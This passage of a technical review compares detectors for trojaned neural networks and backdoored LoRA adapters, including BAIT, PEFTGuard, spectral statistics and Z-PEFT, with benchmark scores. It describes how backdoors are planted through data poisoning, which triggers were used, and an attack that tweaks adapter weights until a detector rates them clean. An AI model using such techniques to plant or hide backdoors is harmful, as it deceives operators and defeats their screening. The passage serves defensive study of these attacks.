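The April 2024 round is the only one in the programme known to have included LoRA. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), the catalogue entry for the training data, the organisers refined Llama 2 models with fine-tuning and LoRA and poisoned "a known percentage" of them, but the entry does not include the figure. The 12 labelled models and 12 test models together take up about 305 gigabytes, or 12.7 each, which is close to the size of a complete 7-billion-parameter model. NIST therefore probably merged the LoRA changes into the base weights, in which case a team that wanted ΔW would have had to subtract the public base model first.

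The Purdue team won with a method called BAIT, which looks for the trojan's output instead of its trigger. It exploits a side effect of training a model to produce a fixed sentence. Once the model has the first word, it tends to produce the rest, even if the trigger is missing. BAIT uses this in four steps:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and add one token from the vocabulary as the start of the answer.
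2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
3. Keep the most likely tokens, extend the answer with them, and drop sequences about which the model is too uncertain.
4. Repeat for every possible first token, and flag the model if some sequence stays very likely from start to finish.

BAIT scored an AUROC of 1.00 on the Llama 2 models, and again on a revised version of the round without retuning. Across 125 language models, including some that the BAIT team had poisoned, it averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for five other methods adapted to the task. SRI also reached 1.00 in the Llama 2 round, by measuring how much more likely a sequence's ending is after its beginning than in general. Sequences that a model has memorised score high on this measure.

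Both methods run the model and read its output probabilities, so neither is a weight-only screen. They don't need dangerous prompts or a judge for the answers, so an operator could automate them. But the test included only 12 models. If half were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the six.

The trojans were also unusually easy to find. The organisers had trained the models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and a model would often complete the trigger itself. Given "mercury", it continued with "laboratory thermometer", because it had been trained on that phrase so often. The organisers then designed a subtler trojan, which makes the model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product. These models wrote advertisements that were not in their training data, so there may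 be no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

Personal adapters could also cause false positives. BAIT could mistake a user's habitual email sign-off for a planted response, because both are memorised sequences. The sign-off might also mislead a spectral screen.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem and write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. This seems to conflict with two perfect scores, unless those scores mainly reflect the simple trojans in the test. The case against weight analysis on language models is also weaker than it seems, because the final report's tables of weight-analysis scores stop at the round before Llama 2, and 12 labelled models are very few for training a classifier. An operator could make thousands of labelled adapters at a modest cost, so adapter classifiers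 need not face the same shortage of examples.

### Trojans that nobody planted

The TrojAI teams often found triggers in clean models. Reese and colleagues call these triggers natural trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to use the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much as they would a planted one. Natural trojans caused many false alarms in the early image rounds, and Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout the programme. Clean networks that made mistakes on one class also looked trojaned.

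The Purdue team's answer was Ex-Ray, which checks triggers found by another scanner. Suppose the trigger turns pictures of class V into class T. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of the network's units whose activations, when swapped between a V picture and a T picture, also swap the network's classifications. It then finds the units that account for the trigger's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger relies on the ordinary difference between V and T, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. The team reports that Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three scanners, by 17 to 41 percent, 25 percent and 2 to 15 percent respectively.

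Natural and planted triggers are harder to tell apart in a personal adapter. If a user almost always answers "approved" to messages from one colleague, the adapter may learn this as a rule. Anyone who can imitate the colleague's messages could then use the rule as a backdoor, even though nobody planted it. Ex-Ray would not resolve this, since it sorts triggers by whether they follow ordinary differences between classes, and an adapter that writes free text has no classes to compare.

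### What the programme recommends

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. They think no single safeguard is enough, so they advise combining careful data sourcing, records of where a model came from, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring after deployment. Sawers (2026) reports in *Trojan force* that the researchers are particularly concerned about models with public weights, since the people who build on them have little control over how the models were trained. That concern applies less to an operator that trains its own adapters.

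One of the teams proposes detecting trojans with weight analysis as a quick first check and trigger inversion to confirm what it finds. This suits a large fleet, because trigger inversion, which needs more compute, would run only on flagged models. Removing a trojan is still an unsolved problem. On a leaderboard for cleaning language models, the best entry shown scored 0.52, where 1 would mean that the trojan was gone and the model had lost no general ability. The problem is less serious for adapters, because an operator can delete a suspicious one and go back to the base model.

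### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a shorter competition held at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers trained 8,000 networks on four standard image datasets. They made the trojaned networks by fine-tuning clean ones, with extra training objectives that kept the two kinds similar so that existing detectors would find the trojaned networks harder to detect. Seventy teams entered.

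| Task | Networks | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect whether a network is trojaned | 3,000, half trojaned | AUROC 0.74 | AUROC 0.9998 |
| Name the class the trojan leads to | 2,000, all trojaned | 55.7% correct | 98.6% correct |
| Find the trigger's shape and position | 2,000, all trojaned | 6.6% overlap | 28.4% overlap |
| Final round, with harder trojans | 1,000, half trojaned | AUROC 0.60 | AUROC 1.00 |

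Overlap here means the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they cover together. Another track invited teams to design trojans that evade detectors, and the final round used one of the winning designs.

The baselines included Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion tool, and MNTD, which learns a set of test inputs and classifies networks by their outputs on those inputs. Exness, the team that won the detection task, trained simple predictors on simple summary statistics of each layer's weights. This method worked well on three of the four image sets. A team from Indiana University, which reached 1.00 in the final round, applied a time-series classifier directly to the weights. Other teams used trigger inversion. Most winners combined methods, using a different one for each type of network.

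Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that weight classifiers succeeded, and suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. But the organisers made every trojaned network by the same unusual procedure, so a classifier may have learned to recognise traces of the procedure as well as of the trojan. The scores are still impressive, because the organisers designed that procedure to make the weights look normal.

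The results also show that a correct alarm may explain little. The winners detected trojaned networks almost perfectly, but the best attempt to find the trigger overlapped with the true patch by only 28 percent. Entrants in the trigger task already knew that each network had a trojan, so an operator with an unexplained alarm would have less information than they did.

The 2023 edition moved to language models and asked entrants to recover triggers, a task similar to the 2022 trigger track. This task does not measure whether a detector can tell trojaned models from clean ones.

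### What the scores leave out

In both competitions, the organisers made the labelled and hidden networks by the same process, so a detector could learn their choice of model designs, trigger types and training recipe from the examples. An operator could make its own labelled examples by poisoning copies of its adapters, but its detector would then be trained only on attacks the operator had thought of. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often failed when teams moved them from one kind of AI to another, and that adapting them took significant work.

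NIST also left 28,235 models out of the tests, either because they weren't accurate enough or because it had made more than it needed. A service checking customers' adapters can't leave out the badly trained ones. Some users will have only a few dozen messages, so their adapters may fit badly, and TrojAI's detectors mistook that kind of flaw for trojans.

The trojans were artificial, triggered by coloured shapes, random words or fixed sentences. None of the networks had simply become less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the scores don't show whether the methods can detect safety erosion, the change an operator should most expect.

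The share of trojaned networks was also artificial. Half of the networks in the Trojan Detection Challenge's detection track and final round were trojaned. Purdue tested PICCOLO on 3,839 TrojAI text models, of which 1,932 were trojaned, and another scanner on 594 TrojAI object-detection models, of which 290 were trojaned. About half of the 122 open-weight language models in Purdue's test of BAIT were trojaned too, and 12 of the 122 came from the Llama 2 round. Balanced sets are sensible for comparing detectors, but planted backdoors are probably far rarer in a real fleet.

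## Classifiers trained on labelled clean and backdoored adapters

LoRA adapters take so little compute to train that one research group can make thousands, plant backdoors in some, and train a classifier to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones. TrojAI's Llama 2 round, by contrast, gave each team 12 labelled models. Two groups have published weight-only detectors trained on large labelled collections of adapters, and both report perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out adapters. How well these results would apply to personal adapters depends on what the collections contain.

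### Two labelled collections

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) released the larger collection, PADBench, with *PEFTGuard*, a paper presented at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. PADBench contains 13,300 adapters, 5,900 clean and 7,400 backdoored. Llama 2 7B is the base model for 9,300 of them. Eight other base models have 500 adapters each: a larger Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen 1.5, ChatGLM, Flan-T5, the older text model RoBERTa, an image classifier, and a model that answers questions about pictures.

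The text adapters learn to judge film reviews, sort news by topic, answer questions about a passage, or follow general instructions. The researchers planted six kinds of backdoor in them, always by poisoning 5 percent of the training examples.

| Attack | Trigger | Ordinary task | Planted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | One of five rare tokens, such as "cf" | Reviews, news | "positive" or "World" |
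| InsertSent | A fixed sentence | Reviews, news, questions | "positive", "World" or "idiot" |
| Syntactic | A particular sentence structure | Reviews, news | "positive" or "World" |
| StyleBkd | Text in a biblical style | Reviews, news | "positive" or "World" |
| Alpaca | The word "SolidGoldMagikarp" | Instructions | Toxic text |
| Hard | A sentence mentioning Manchester United | Instructions | Toxic text |

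Most of the adapters are ordinary LoRA, but PADBench also has 500 of each of four variants. QLoRA trains on top of a compressed base model, LoRA+ trains A and B at different learning rates, DoRA adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, and AdaLoRA changes the rank during training. Ranks run from 8 to 2,048, and 256 is by far the most common. A rank-256 adapter on Llama 2 7B has about 134 million parameters, 32 times as many as each personal adapter that Sui and colleagues tested.

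Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made a separate, smaller collection for each of their three base models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each collection has 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for building the detector, and 50 of each for the final test. The 400 clean adapters were trained on eight datasets, with 50 adapters per dataset, covering instructions, maths, science questions, reading comprehension, code and sentiment. Half of the poisoned adapters respond to the token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:", with 1, 3 or 5 percent of the training examples poisoned.

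### Using the whole weight difference

Sun and colleagues' detector, also called PEFTGuard, takes in every entry of ΔW for two kinds of matrix. Each attention layer has four: the query and key matrices determine how strongly one word attends to another, the value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the output matrix combines the results. PEFTGuard normally uses the query and value matrices, because these are the ones that most PADBench adapters change. For Llama 2 7B it works as follows:

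1. Multiply out BA for the query and value matrices in all 32 layers. This gives 64 grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers.
2. Stack the grids into one block of about 1.07 billion numbers.
3. Run the block through a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the grids and produces a much smaller summary. Image classifiers do the same with the red, green and blue layers of a photograph.
4. Pass the summary through ordinary neural-network layers that output "clean" or "backdoored".

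Sun and colleagues multiply out BA because the shapes of A and B depend on the rank, while the shape of their product doesn't. This also removes the effect of the arbitrary matrix G. Since the classifier receives individual entries in fixed positions, it could in principle tell a weight change from its negative.

In this form, one adapter takes up about 4 gigabytes of memory. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated that loading 850 training adapters at once would need more than 3 terabytes, which was beyond their hardware.

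Sun and colleagues normally trained a new classifier for each combination of base model, task, attack and adapter type. For each combination, they typically used 400 adapters for training and validation and 100 for testing. They trained each classifier three times and averaged the results. On the 11 combinations of task and attack with Llama 2 7B, accuracy ranged from 98.3 to 100 percent and AUROC from 0.984 to 1.000. The results were just as good across the other language models, and PEFTGuard also reached over 99 percent accuracy on the image classifier and on the model that answers questions about pictures.

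These results are not fully independent, because the four attacks on film reviews share one set of clean adapters, as do the four on news. Good results on all four film-review attacks therefore cover only one set of clean adapters.

PEFTGuard needed few training examples. Trained on 100 labelled adapters, it was 97 percent accurate on one of the instruction-following attacks, and with 200 or more it was 100 percent accurate. This is encouraging for an operator, who would have to make a labelled set for its own base model.

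Older detectors did much worse on the same adapters. On film reviews with RoBERTa, PICCOLO (the Purdue trigger-inversion tool from TrojAI) was 76 percent accurate, MNTD was 88 percent accurate, and two others did no better than guessing. On the instruction-following task, only MNTD could run, and it scored 51 percent. Most of these tools were designed for models that choose between a few labels, so these results reflect the gap in the available tools more than the difficulty of the problem.

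When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring entries, accuracy fell from 98 to 50 percent. A layer that keeps the largest entry in each neighbourhood gave 89 percent. The difference between clean and backdoored adapters therefore seems to lie in fine detail or in a few large entries, which averaging obscures.

### How far PEFTGuard transfers, by its makers' account

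Sun and colleagues claim that PEFTGuard also works on kinds of adapter that were not in its training data. The evidence is strong for rank, since a classifier trained only on rank-256 adapters was 96 to 100 percent accurate on ranks from 8 to 2,048. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA was at least 99 percent accurate on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA.

On AdaLoRA, the classifier's accuracy was 50 percent and its AUROC was 0.000, so every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA separates the same adapters perfectly, so the backdoored and clean adapters do differ, but in the opposite direction from the one the first classifier learned. Sun and colleagues suspect that AdaLoRA's changing rank causes this reversal.

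Transfer between attacks was weaker. Each classifier was trained on one of four news attacks and tested on the other three, which gives 12 pairs. Training on the sentence-structure trigger and testing on the biblical style gave 95 percent accuracy. The other 11 pairs gave between 50 and 64 percent, although their AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.97. So the classifiers often ranked the adapters roughly correctly but had the cut-off in the wrong place. An operator facing an unknown attack would have the same problem, because they would have no labelled examples of that attack for setting the cut-off.

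To improve on this, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on three attacks at once, with an extra objective that pulls adapters with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. They averaged the weights of three such classifiers, and the combined classifier was 90 to 95 percent accurate on the attack left out of training.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a copy of the detector on PADBench, then adjusts a finished adapter's weights until the copy classifies it as clean. At one setting, PEFTGuard missed 65 percent of the altered adapters. Their ordinary accuracy stayed at 97 percent, and the backdoor still worked 79 percent of the time on average. Sun and colleagues regard the backdoor's reduced reliability as a considerable drawback for the attacker, but many attackers would probably accept it. Personal adapters are better protected against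 this attack, since someone who slips messages into a user's history can't edit the finished weights.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use 20 numbers per adapter, compared with a billion for PEFTGuard. They compute the five statistics listed in the table below for each of the four attention matrices in layer 21. They randomly assign 80 percent of the 500 calibration adapters to training and the rest to validation. Then they subtract each statistic's training average and divide by its standard deviation, so that all 20 are on the same scale.

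The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

The cut-off comes from the scores of about 100 validation adapters. If every poisoned adapter scores higher than every clean one, the cut-off is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. For example, if those scores are 0.20 and 0.60, the cut-off is 0.30. The cut-off therefore depends on only two adapters, and an unusual clean adapter in the fleet could easily score higher than any of the 80 or so clean ones in the validation set.

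If the scores overlap, the researchers choose the cut-off with the largest difference between the share of poisoned adapters caught and the share of clean adapters flagged. This rule would suit an operator badly. It selects a cut-off that catches 95 percent of poisoned adapters and flags 5 percent of clean ones (a difference of 0.90) over one that catches 85 percent and flags 0.1 percent (0.849), even though the first produces fifty times as many false alarms.

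The first version of this work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, came out in February 2026 and covered only Llama 3.2 3B. It reported 97 percent accuracy and under 2 percent false positives on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Labelling every adapter clean would have been 80 percent accurate. If the reported figures cover all 500 adapters, the detector made about 15 mistakes, fewer than 8 of them false alarms, so it missed roughly 8 or more of the 100 poisoned adapters.

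According to Pitzalis and colleagues, the earlier version combined the attention matrices and computed five numbers in total. The revised version keeps the four matrices separate. It made no mistakes on the 100 test adapters for any of the three base models.

No single statistic does as well. For each base model, the table shows the AUROC of each statistic used alone, averaged over the four matrices.

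| Base model | Largest singular value | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Entropy | Kurtosis of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.639 | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.820 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.651 | 0.597 | 0.800 | 0.748 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.619 | 0.570 | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

The best statistic and the most useful matrices differ from model to model. The Qwen detector gives most weight to the value matrix, the Gemma detector to query and value, and the Llama detector spreads its weight over query, key and output. In a separate comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the statistics more than poisoning did. Each base model therefore needs its own detector. This is a small burden for a service with one base model, but the service will need a new detector each time it upgrades that model.

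### Which layer and which matrices

The choice of layer matters a great deal. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured separability scores of 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank mattered less at layer 21, where the score was 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32.

The score is an average of four measures of how well clean and poisoned adapters separate, each rescaled so that the worst setting tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. A score of 0.07 means that layer 9 ranked near the bottom of the settings tested, but detection may still have worked there. An operator would have to repeat this search for its own model, and could only use poisoned adapters it had made itself. The layer that works best for those may not be the best for a different backdoor.

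Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues appear to have applied LoRA only at the chosen layer, so that layer had to hold everything the adapter learned, including the backdoor. An ordinary adapter changes many layers and often the feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately after attention. Neither collection includes adapters of that kind.

Lelle found that a backdoor can depend mostly on the feed-forward blocks. He ran a poisoned adapter on 30 inputs containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. With no replacement, the backdoor worked 73 percent of the time. Replacing the value matrices' outputs never brought this rate below 47 percent, while replacing the outputs of one type of feed-forward matrix at layers 18 to 21 cut it to 3 percent.

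He tested only one pair of adapters in this way, and in his wider set the average size of the attention changes still separated clean from poisoned adapters with an AUROC of 0.90. But a detector restricted to attention would leave out the matrices that had most of the effect.

### Telling two training recipes apart

In each of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' collections, the 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters use the same datasets, two triggers, planted response and poisoning rates as the calibration adapters, and differ only in their random seeds. Most of PEFTGuard's near-perfect scores come from the same kind of test, in which the new adapters are made the same way as those used to train the classifier.

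A perfect score on such a test shows that the classifier didn't merely memorise individual adapters, and that the two training recipes change the weights in different ways. It doesn't show that all backdoors share this difference, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

In the collections of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, concentration separated clean from backdoored adapters fairly well, while the size of the change hardly did. In Lelle's main set of 34 adapters, by contrast, several measures of size had AUROCs above 0.98, while concentration was close to useless, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64.

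The clean adapters may explain the contradiction. Lelle trained all of his on one task, so a small extra change from the poisoned examples could stand out. The other study's clean adapters came from eight tasks, and differences between tasks in the size of the weight changes could have hidden such a change. Lelle had only four clean adapters, so his figures are rough. But if this explanation is right, the statistic that reveals a backdoor depends on the harmless adapters used for comparison, and those of a million users would resemble neither collection.

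Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the ordinary tasks of their clean adapters, but for the poisoned ones they list only triggers and poisoning rates. If the poisoned adapters learned a narrower range of ordinary tasks than the clean ones, part of the detector's score could have come from recognising the tasks instead of the poisoning.

PADBench provides more direct evidence that an adapter correctly labelled as backdoored may not be dangerous. Its 250 backdoored AdaLoRA adapters produced the planted toxic response on only 11 percent of inputs with the trigger, yet PEFTGuard identified them with 100 percent accuracy when trained on AdaLoRA adapters. Sun and colleagues included weak backdoors on purpose, because even a model that rarely misbehaves is a risk. That is reasonable, and an operator might well want to know that somebody had poisoned a user's data. But the classifier evidently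 detects the poisoned training, not how often the adapter misbehaves.

Later results support this reading. When Pitzalis and colleagues tested the detectors on attacks missing from the training data, mean AUROC was 0.84 for PEFTGuard and 0.47 for the first version of the spectral detector.

Both detectors' training labels also omit whether a backdoor is dangerous, which depends on what the response does and who can trigger it. In PADBench, an adapter counts as backdoored if it sorts biblical-sounding news under "World", a rule about as simple as a user's habitual sign-off. The detectors would be even less suited to an adapter that had lost its refusals without any trigger, because neither collection has a labelled example of one.

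An operator has an advantage over these researchers because it chooses the base model, rank and training procedure for its whole fleet. It can therefore use real personal adapters as its clean examples and remove many of the accidental differences between the clean and backdoored groups.

The operator could also add a control that both collections lack: adapters with a harmless rule planted in the same way as a backdoor. For instance, 3 percent of the training examples could contain "Important update:" followed by a polite greeting. The operator would label these adapters clean and test whether the classifier could still separate them from the poisoned ones. If it could not, the screen would flag adapters that had learned people's ordinary habits along with the backdoored ones. PEFTGuard needed only about 200 labelled adapters to reach its best accuracy on one attack, so the experiment would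 be small.

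## How weight classifiers perform on unfamiliar attacks, adapter types and base models

A detector that recognises backdoored adapters made by one recipe may fail on adapters made by another. Two studies from 2026 tested this. In August, Pitzalis and colleagues at the University of Pisa introduced the detector Z-PEFT and tested it on attacks, ranks and adapter types missing from its training data. They also tested PEFTGuard and the spectral detector on the unfamiliar attacks. In a single-author preprint from May, Lelle took one weight statistic that worked perfectly on a small language model and tested it on a larger model, a model from a different family, and at other ranks.

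### One summary per attention head

Z-PEFT uses far fewer numbers than PEFTGuard, which reads every entry of the weight difference, and far more than the spectral detector, which reduces a single layer to a handful of statistics. For Llama 2 7B it works as follows:

1. In each of the 32 layers, take ΔW for the query matrix and ΔW for the value matrix, and add them together to get a third matrix.
2. Cut each of the three matrices into 32 blocks, one per attention head.
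3. Describe each block by 16 numbers computed from its singular values. These are the eight largest singular values, their sum, the sum of their squares, the Frobenius norm, the stable rank, the entropy, the effective rank, the concentration and the kurtosis.
4. Join the numbers in a fixed order, put them on a common scale, and give them to a logistic regression.

This gives 49,152 numbers per adapter, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard needs. The classifier still has many more inputs than training examples (850 in the main experiment), so it could easily fit chance patterns. Pitzalis and colleagues reduce this risk by penalizing large classifier weights.

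Z-PEFT argues that singular values should carry over to new attacks better than raw entries do, because a classifier trained on raw entries can learn details specific to one trigger that won't recur in the next attack. The disadvantage is that Z-PEFT, like other spectral detectors, gives an adapter and its exact negative the same score.

### Attacks missing from the training data

The main tests used PADBench's news adapters, which sort articles by topic and carry one of four backdoors. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained each detector on one attack and tested it on the other three, the average AUROC was 0.872 for Z-PEFT, 0.815 for PEFTGuard and 0.479 for the spectral detector. Z-PEFT's AUROC for each pair of training and test attacks ranged from 0.601 to 0.996, and PEFTGuard scored higher on 4 of the 12 pairs.

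They then trained on three attacks at once and tested on the fourth. The table shows AUROC.

| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Spectral detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare tokens | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

Training on more attacks did not always help. A Z-PEFT classifier trained only on the biblical-style attack scored 0.996 on the sentence-structure attack, but adding two more training attacks lowered this to 0.910. Training on three attacks averaged 0.943 across the four attacks, about the same as the 0.945 from training on the best single one. An operator can't know in advance which single attack will be best to train on, so the three-attack average is the more realistic guide.

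The comparison may be unfair to PEFTGuard because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours, when it had gone through the examples almost three times. Sun and colleagues used extra training measures designed for unfamiliar attacks and got 90 to 95 percent accuracy from PEFTGuard on the attack they left out of training. The time-limited version reached only 78 to 87 percent.

These tests also used new triggers but a familiar ordinary task, since every adapter, clean or backdoored, had learned to sort news. A broader experiment mixed four training datasets, six attacks, five adapter types and ranks from 8 to 2,048. With one attack at a time left out, Z-PEFT scored between 0.878 and 0.998 on the news attacks, but only 0.635 on the "SolidGoldMagikarp" attack, which makes the model write toxic text.

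When the training data included that attack, Z-PEFT separated the same kind of adapter perfectly. The backdoor left a clear trace in the weights, but the detector needed training examples of it to recognise that trace. Training on another backdoor that produces toxic text, planted with the same ordinary data, had helped little.

Training on the broad mixture also lowered Z-PEFT's score on one attack. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on that attack alone at several ranks and tested it on the attack at rank 256, it scored 0.9999. When they trained it on the whole mixture, leaving out rank 256 for that attack, it scored 0.887. An operator that uses one rank and one kind of adapter would probably do better with a detector trained only on those.

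### What the reported accuracy means

Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies of 89 to 97 percent for Z-PEFT in the four tests with one news attack left out. They flagged the n adapters with the highest scores, where n was the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set. An operator would not know this number, so could not get these figures in practice. The researchers chose the cut-off this way to measure how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones without also testing a method for choosing cut-offs, and they warn against treating the results as accuracy in deployment.

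This rule flags exactly as many adapters as are backdoored, so each missed backdoor comes with one false alarm. In a test with 100 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, 93 percent accuracy would mean seven misses and seven false alarms. An operator who doesn't know how many adapters are backdoored would have to set the cut-off another way, and could easily get many more misses or many more false alarms.

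### Why the spectral detector did so badly

The spectral detector's mean AUROC of 0.468 is slightly worse than guessing, although Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report perfect scores for their detector. The two results concern different versions. Pitzalis and colleagues cite the February 2026 paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, and the detector they describe matches the one in that paper, which adds the query, key, value and output matrices of layer 21 together before computing its five statistics:

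ΔW = ΔW_q + ΔW_k + ΔW_v + ΔW_o

The sum no longer shows which matrix changed. These tests don't cover the revised detector, which keeps the matrices separate.

The earlier version was 97 percent accurate in a held-out test on 100 of its makers' own adapters. It caught 48 of the 50 poisoned adapters and wrongly flagged one of the 50 clean ones.

The classifier failed on PADBench even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, so unfamiliar attacks can't explain its failure. Its AUROC was 0.452 for rare tokens, 0.413 for sentence structure and 0.640 for biblical style. Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard scored at least 0.996 under the same conditions.

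The kind of adapter is the more likely explanation. The detector's makers trained adapters that appear to change only layer 21, which the detector reads, while PADBench's Llama 2 adapters spread their changes over 32 layers. PADBench's adapters also mostly have rank 256 instead of 16, and the benchmark supplies only their query and value matrices. The study doesn't show which difference matters most. The revised detector also reads a single layer, so it may have similar trouble with ordinary adapters.

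### Ranks and adapter types

Z-PEFT performed well on unfamiliar ranks. Pitzalis and colleagues took adapters that all carried the same attack, left one rank at a time out of training, and got an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every rank from 8 to 1,024 and 0.96 for rank 2,048. Z-PEFT also performed well on four of the five adapter types, scoring at least 0.992 on DoRA, LoRA+, QLoRA and ordinary LoRA when each was left out of training.

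When trained without AdaLoRA adapters, Z-PEFT scored 0.263 on them, mostly ranking clean adapters above backdoored ones, as PEFTGuard had done. The two detectors read the weights in very different ways, so the reversal probably comes from the adapters. Pitzalis and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, suspect that AdaLoRA's changing rank is the cause. When Pitzalis and colleagues added AdaLoRA adapters to the training data, Z-PEFT separated clean from backdoored ones perfectly, relying mostly on the stable rank.

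A detector that rates clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones is worse than one that has stopped working, because the operator would clear the bad adapters and investigate the good ones. Lelle found this reversal in STRIP, a different method that runs the model. STRIP mixes other text into an input and treats steady answers as suspicious, based on the assumption that a trigger keeps the answer the same. In a sample of six adapters, the clean ones gave steadier answers than the poisoned ones, and STRIP rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one.

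An operator can avoid the AdaLoRA problem by using the same type for all its adapters. It should still use labelled adapters from its own training system to check that high scores indicate backdoors.

### A perfect score with a narrow margin

Lelle began with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. His rank-16 adapters classify text as a prompt injection or as harmless, and each one modifies 196 matrices. For each matrix, he computed the size of the change, divided by a term that allows for the matrix's shape:

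s = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm. He then reduced the measurements for each adapter to 19 candidate statistics. The best was the standard deviation of s across the 196 matrices, which is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others. It separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones perfectly, in under one second per adapter on a single CPU thread.

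The clean adapters scored between 10.24 and 10.52 (in units of 10⁻⁵, as in the rest of this section), and the poisoned ones between 10.62 and 11.19. The gap between the groups is only 0.10, about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters. Lelle describes the gap as roughly ten times larger than that spread, which doesn't match his own figures.

Lelle's cut-off also guaranteed no false positives, because he set it at the highest score among his four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have had a one in five chance of scoring above it, because each of the five is equally likely to score highest. The expected false positive rate for new clean adapters is therefore 20 percent. Lelle warns that four clean adapters are too few to represent clean adapters in general.

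### Seed noise on a larger model

Lelle then repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, training 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters, range of scores | 10.24–10.52 | 5.78–6.32 |
| Poisoned adapters, range of scores | 10.62–11.19 | 5.73–6.42 |
| Average shift caused by poisoning | 0.46 | 0.053 |
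| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

The signal-to-noise ratio is the average shift in score caused by poisoning, divided by the standard deviation of scores among clean adapters. It was about 4 on the smaller model and about 0.25 on the larger one, where the shift was about a ninth as large and the standard deviation was roughly double.

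The noise came from the random seed. On the 7B model, every adapter trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00, and every one trained with seed 2 scored between 6.14 and 6.38, whether or not it was poisoned. The score therefore separated the two seeds much better than it separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. Lelle attributes the differences to the random starting weights, but the seed also set the order of the training examples and the choice of which to poison, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

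Weak backdoors don't explain the failure either. One group of three poisoned adapters gave the attacker's answer on 96 percent of inputs with the trigger, but their average score was 6.13, the same as that of the clean adapters. None of the other statistics worked much better. The best had an AUROC of 0.697 and detected 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

An operator could remove some of this noise by starting every user's adapter from the same random values. The ranges Lelle reports suggest that his statistic still wouldn't separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. Among the adapters trained with seed 1, the clean one scored 5.78 and the five poisoned ones scored 5.73, 5.76, 5.77, 5.80 and 6.00. The adapter that scored 5.80 had a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. Users' adapters would also differ in task and training data, while all of Lelle's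 learned the same task from nearly the same data.

### Other base models

Clean and poisoned adapters were distinguishable again on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from a different family, but with a different statistic. The standard deviation, which had worked well on the small Qwen model, scored 0.556. The average of s across all the matrices separated the two groups perfectly, as did three related statistics. Lelle suggests that the backdoor changed a few matrices a lot in the Qwen model and all of them a little in the Llama model.

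This result rests on three clean and three poisoned adapters. An uninformative statistic would still have a 1 in 20 chance of giving the three poisoned adapters the highest scores. Lelle compared many statistics, so one could separate the two groups perfectly by chance, and he calls the evidence weak. An operator with a new base model would also have to choose among many statistics, and would need a second set of labelled adapters to check the chosen one.

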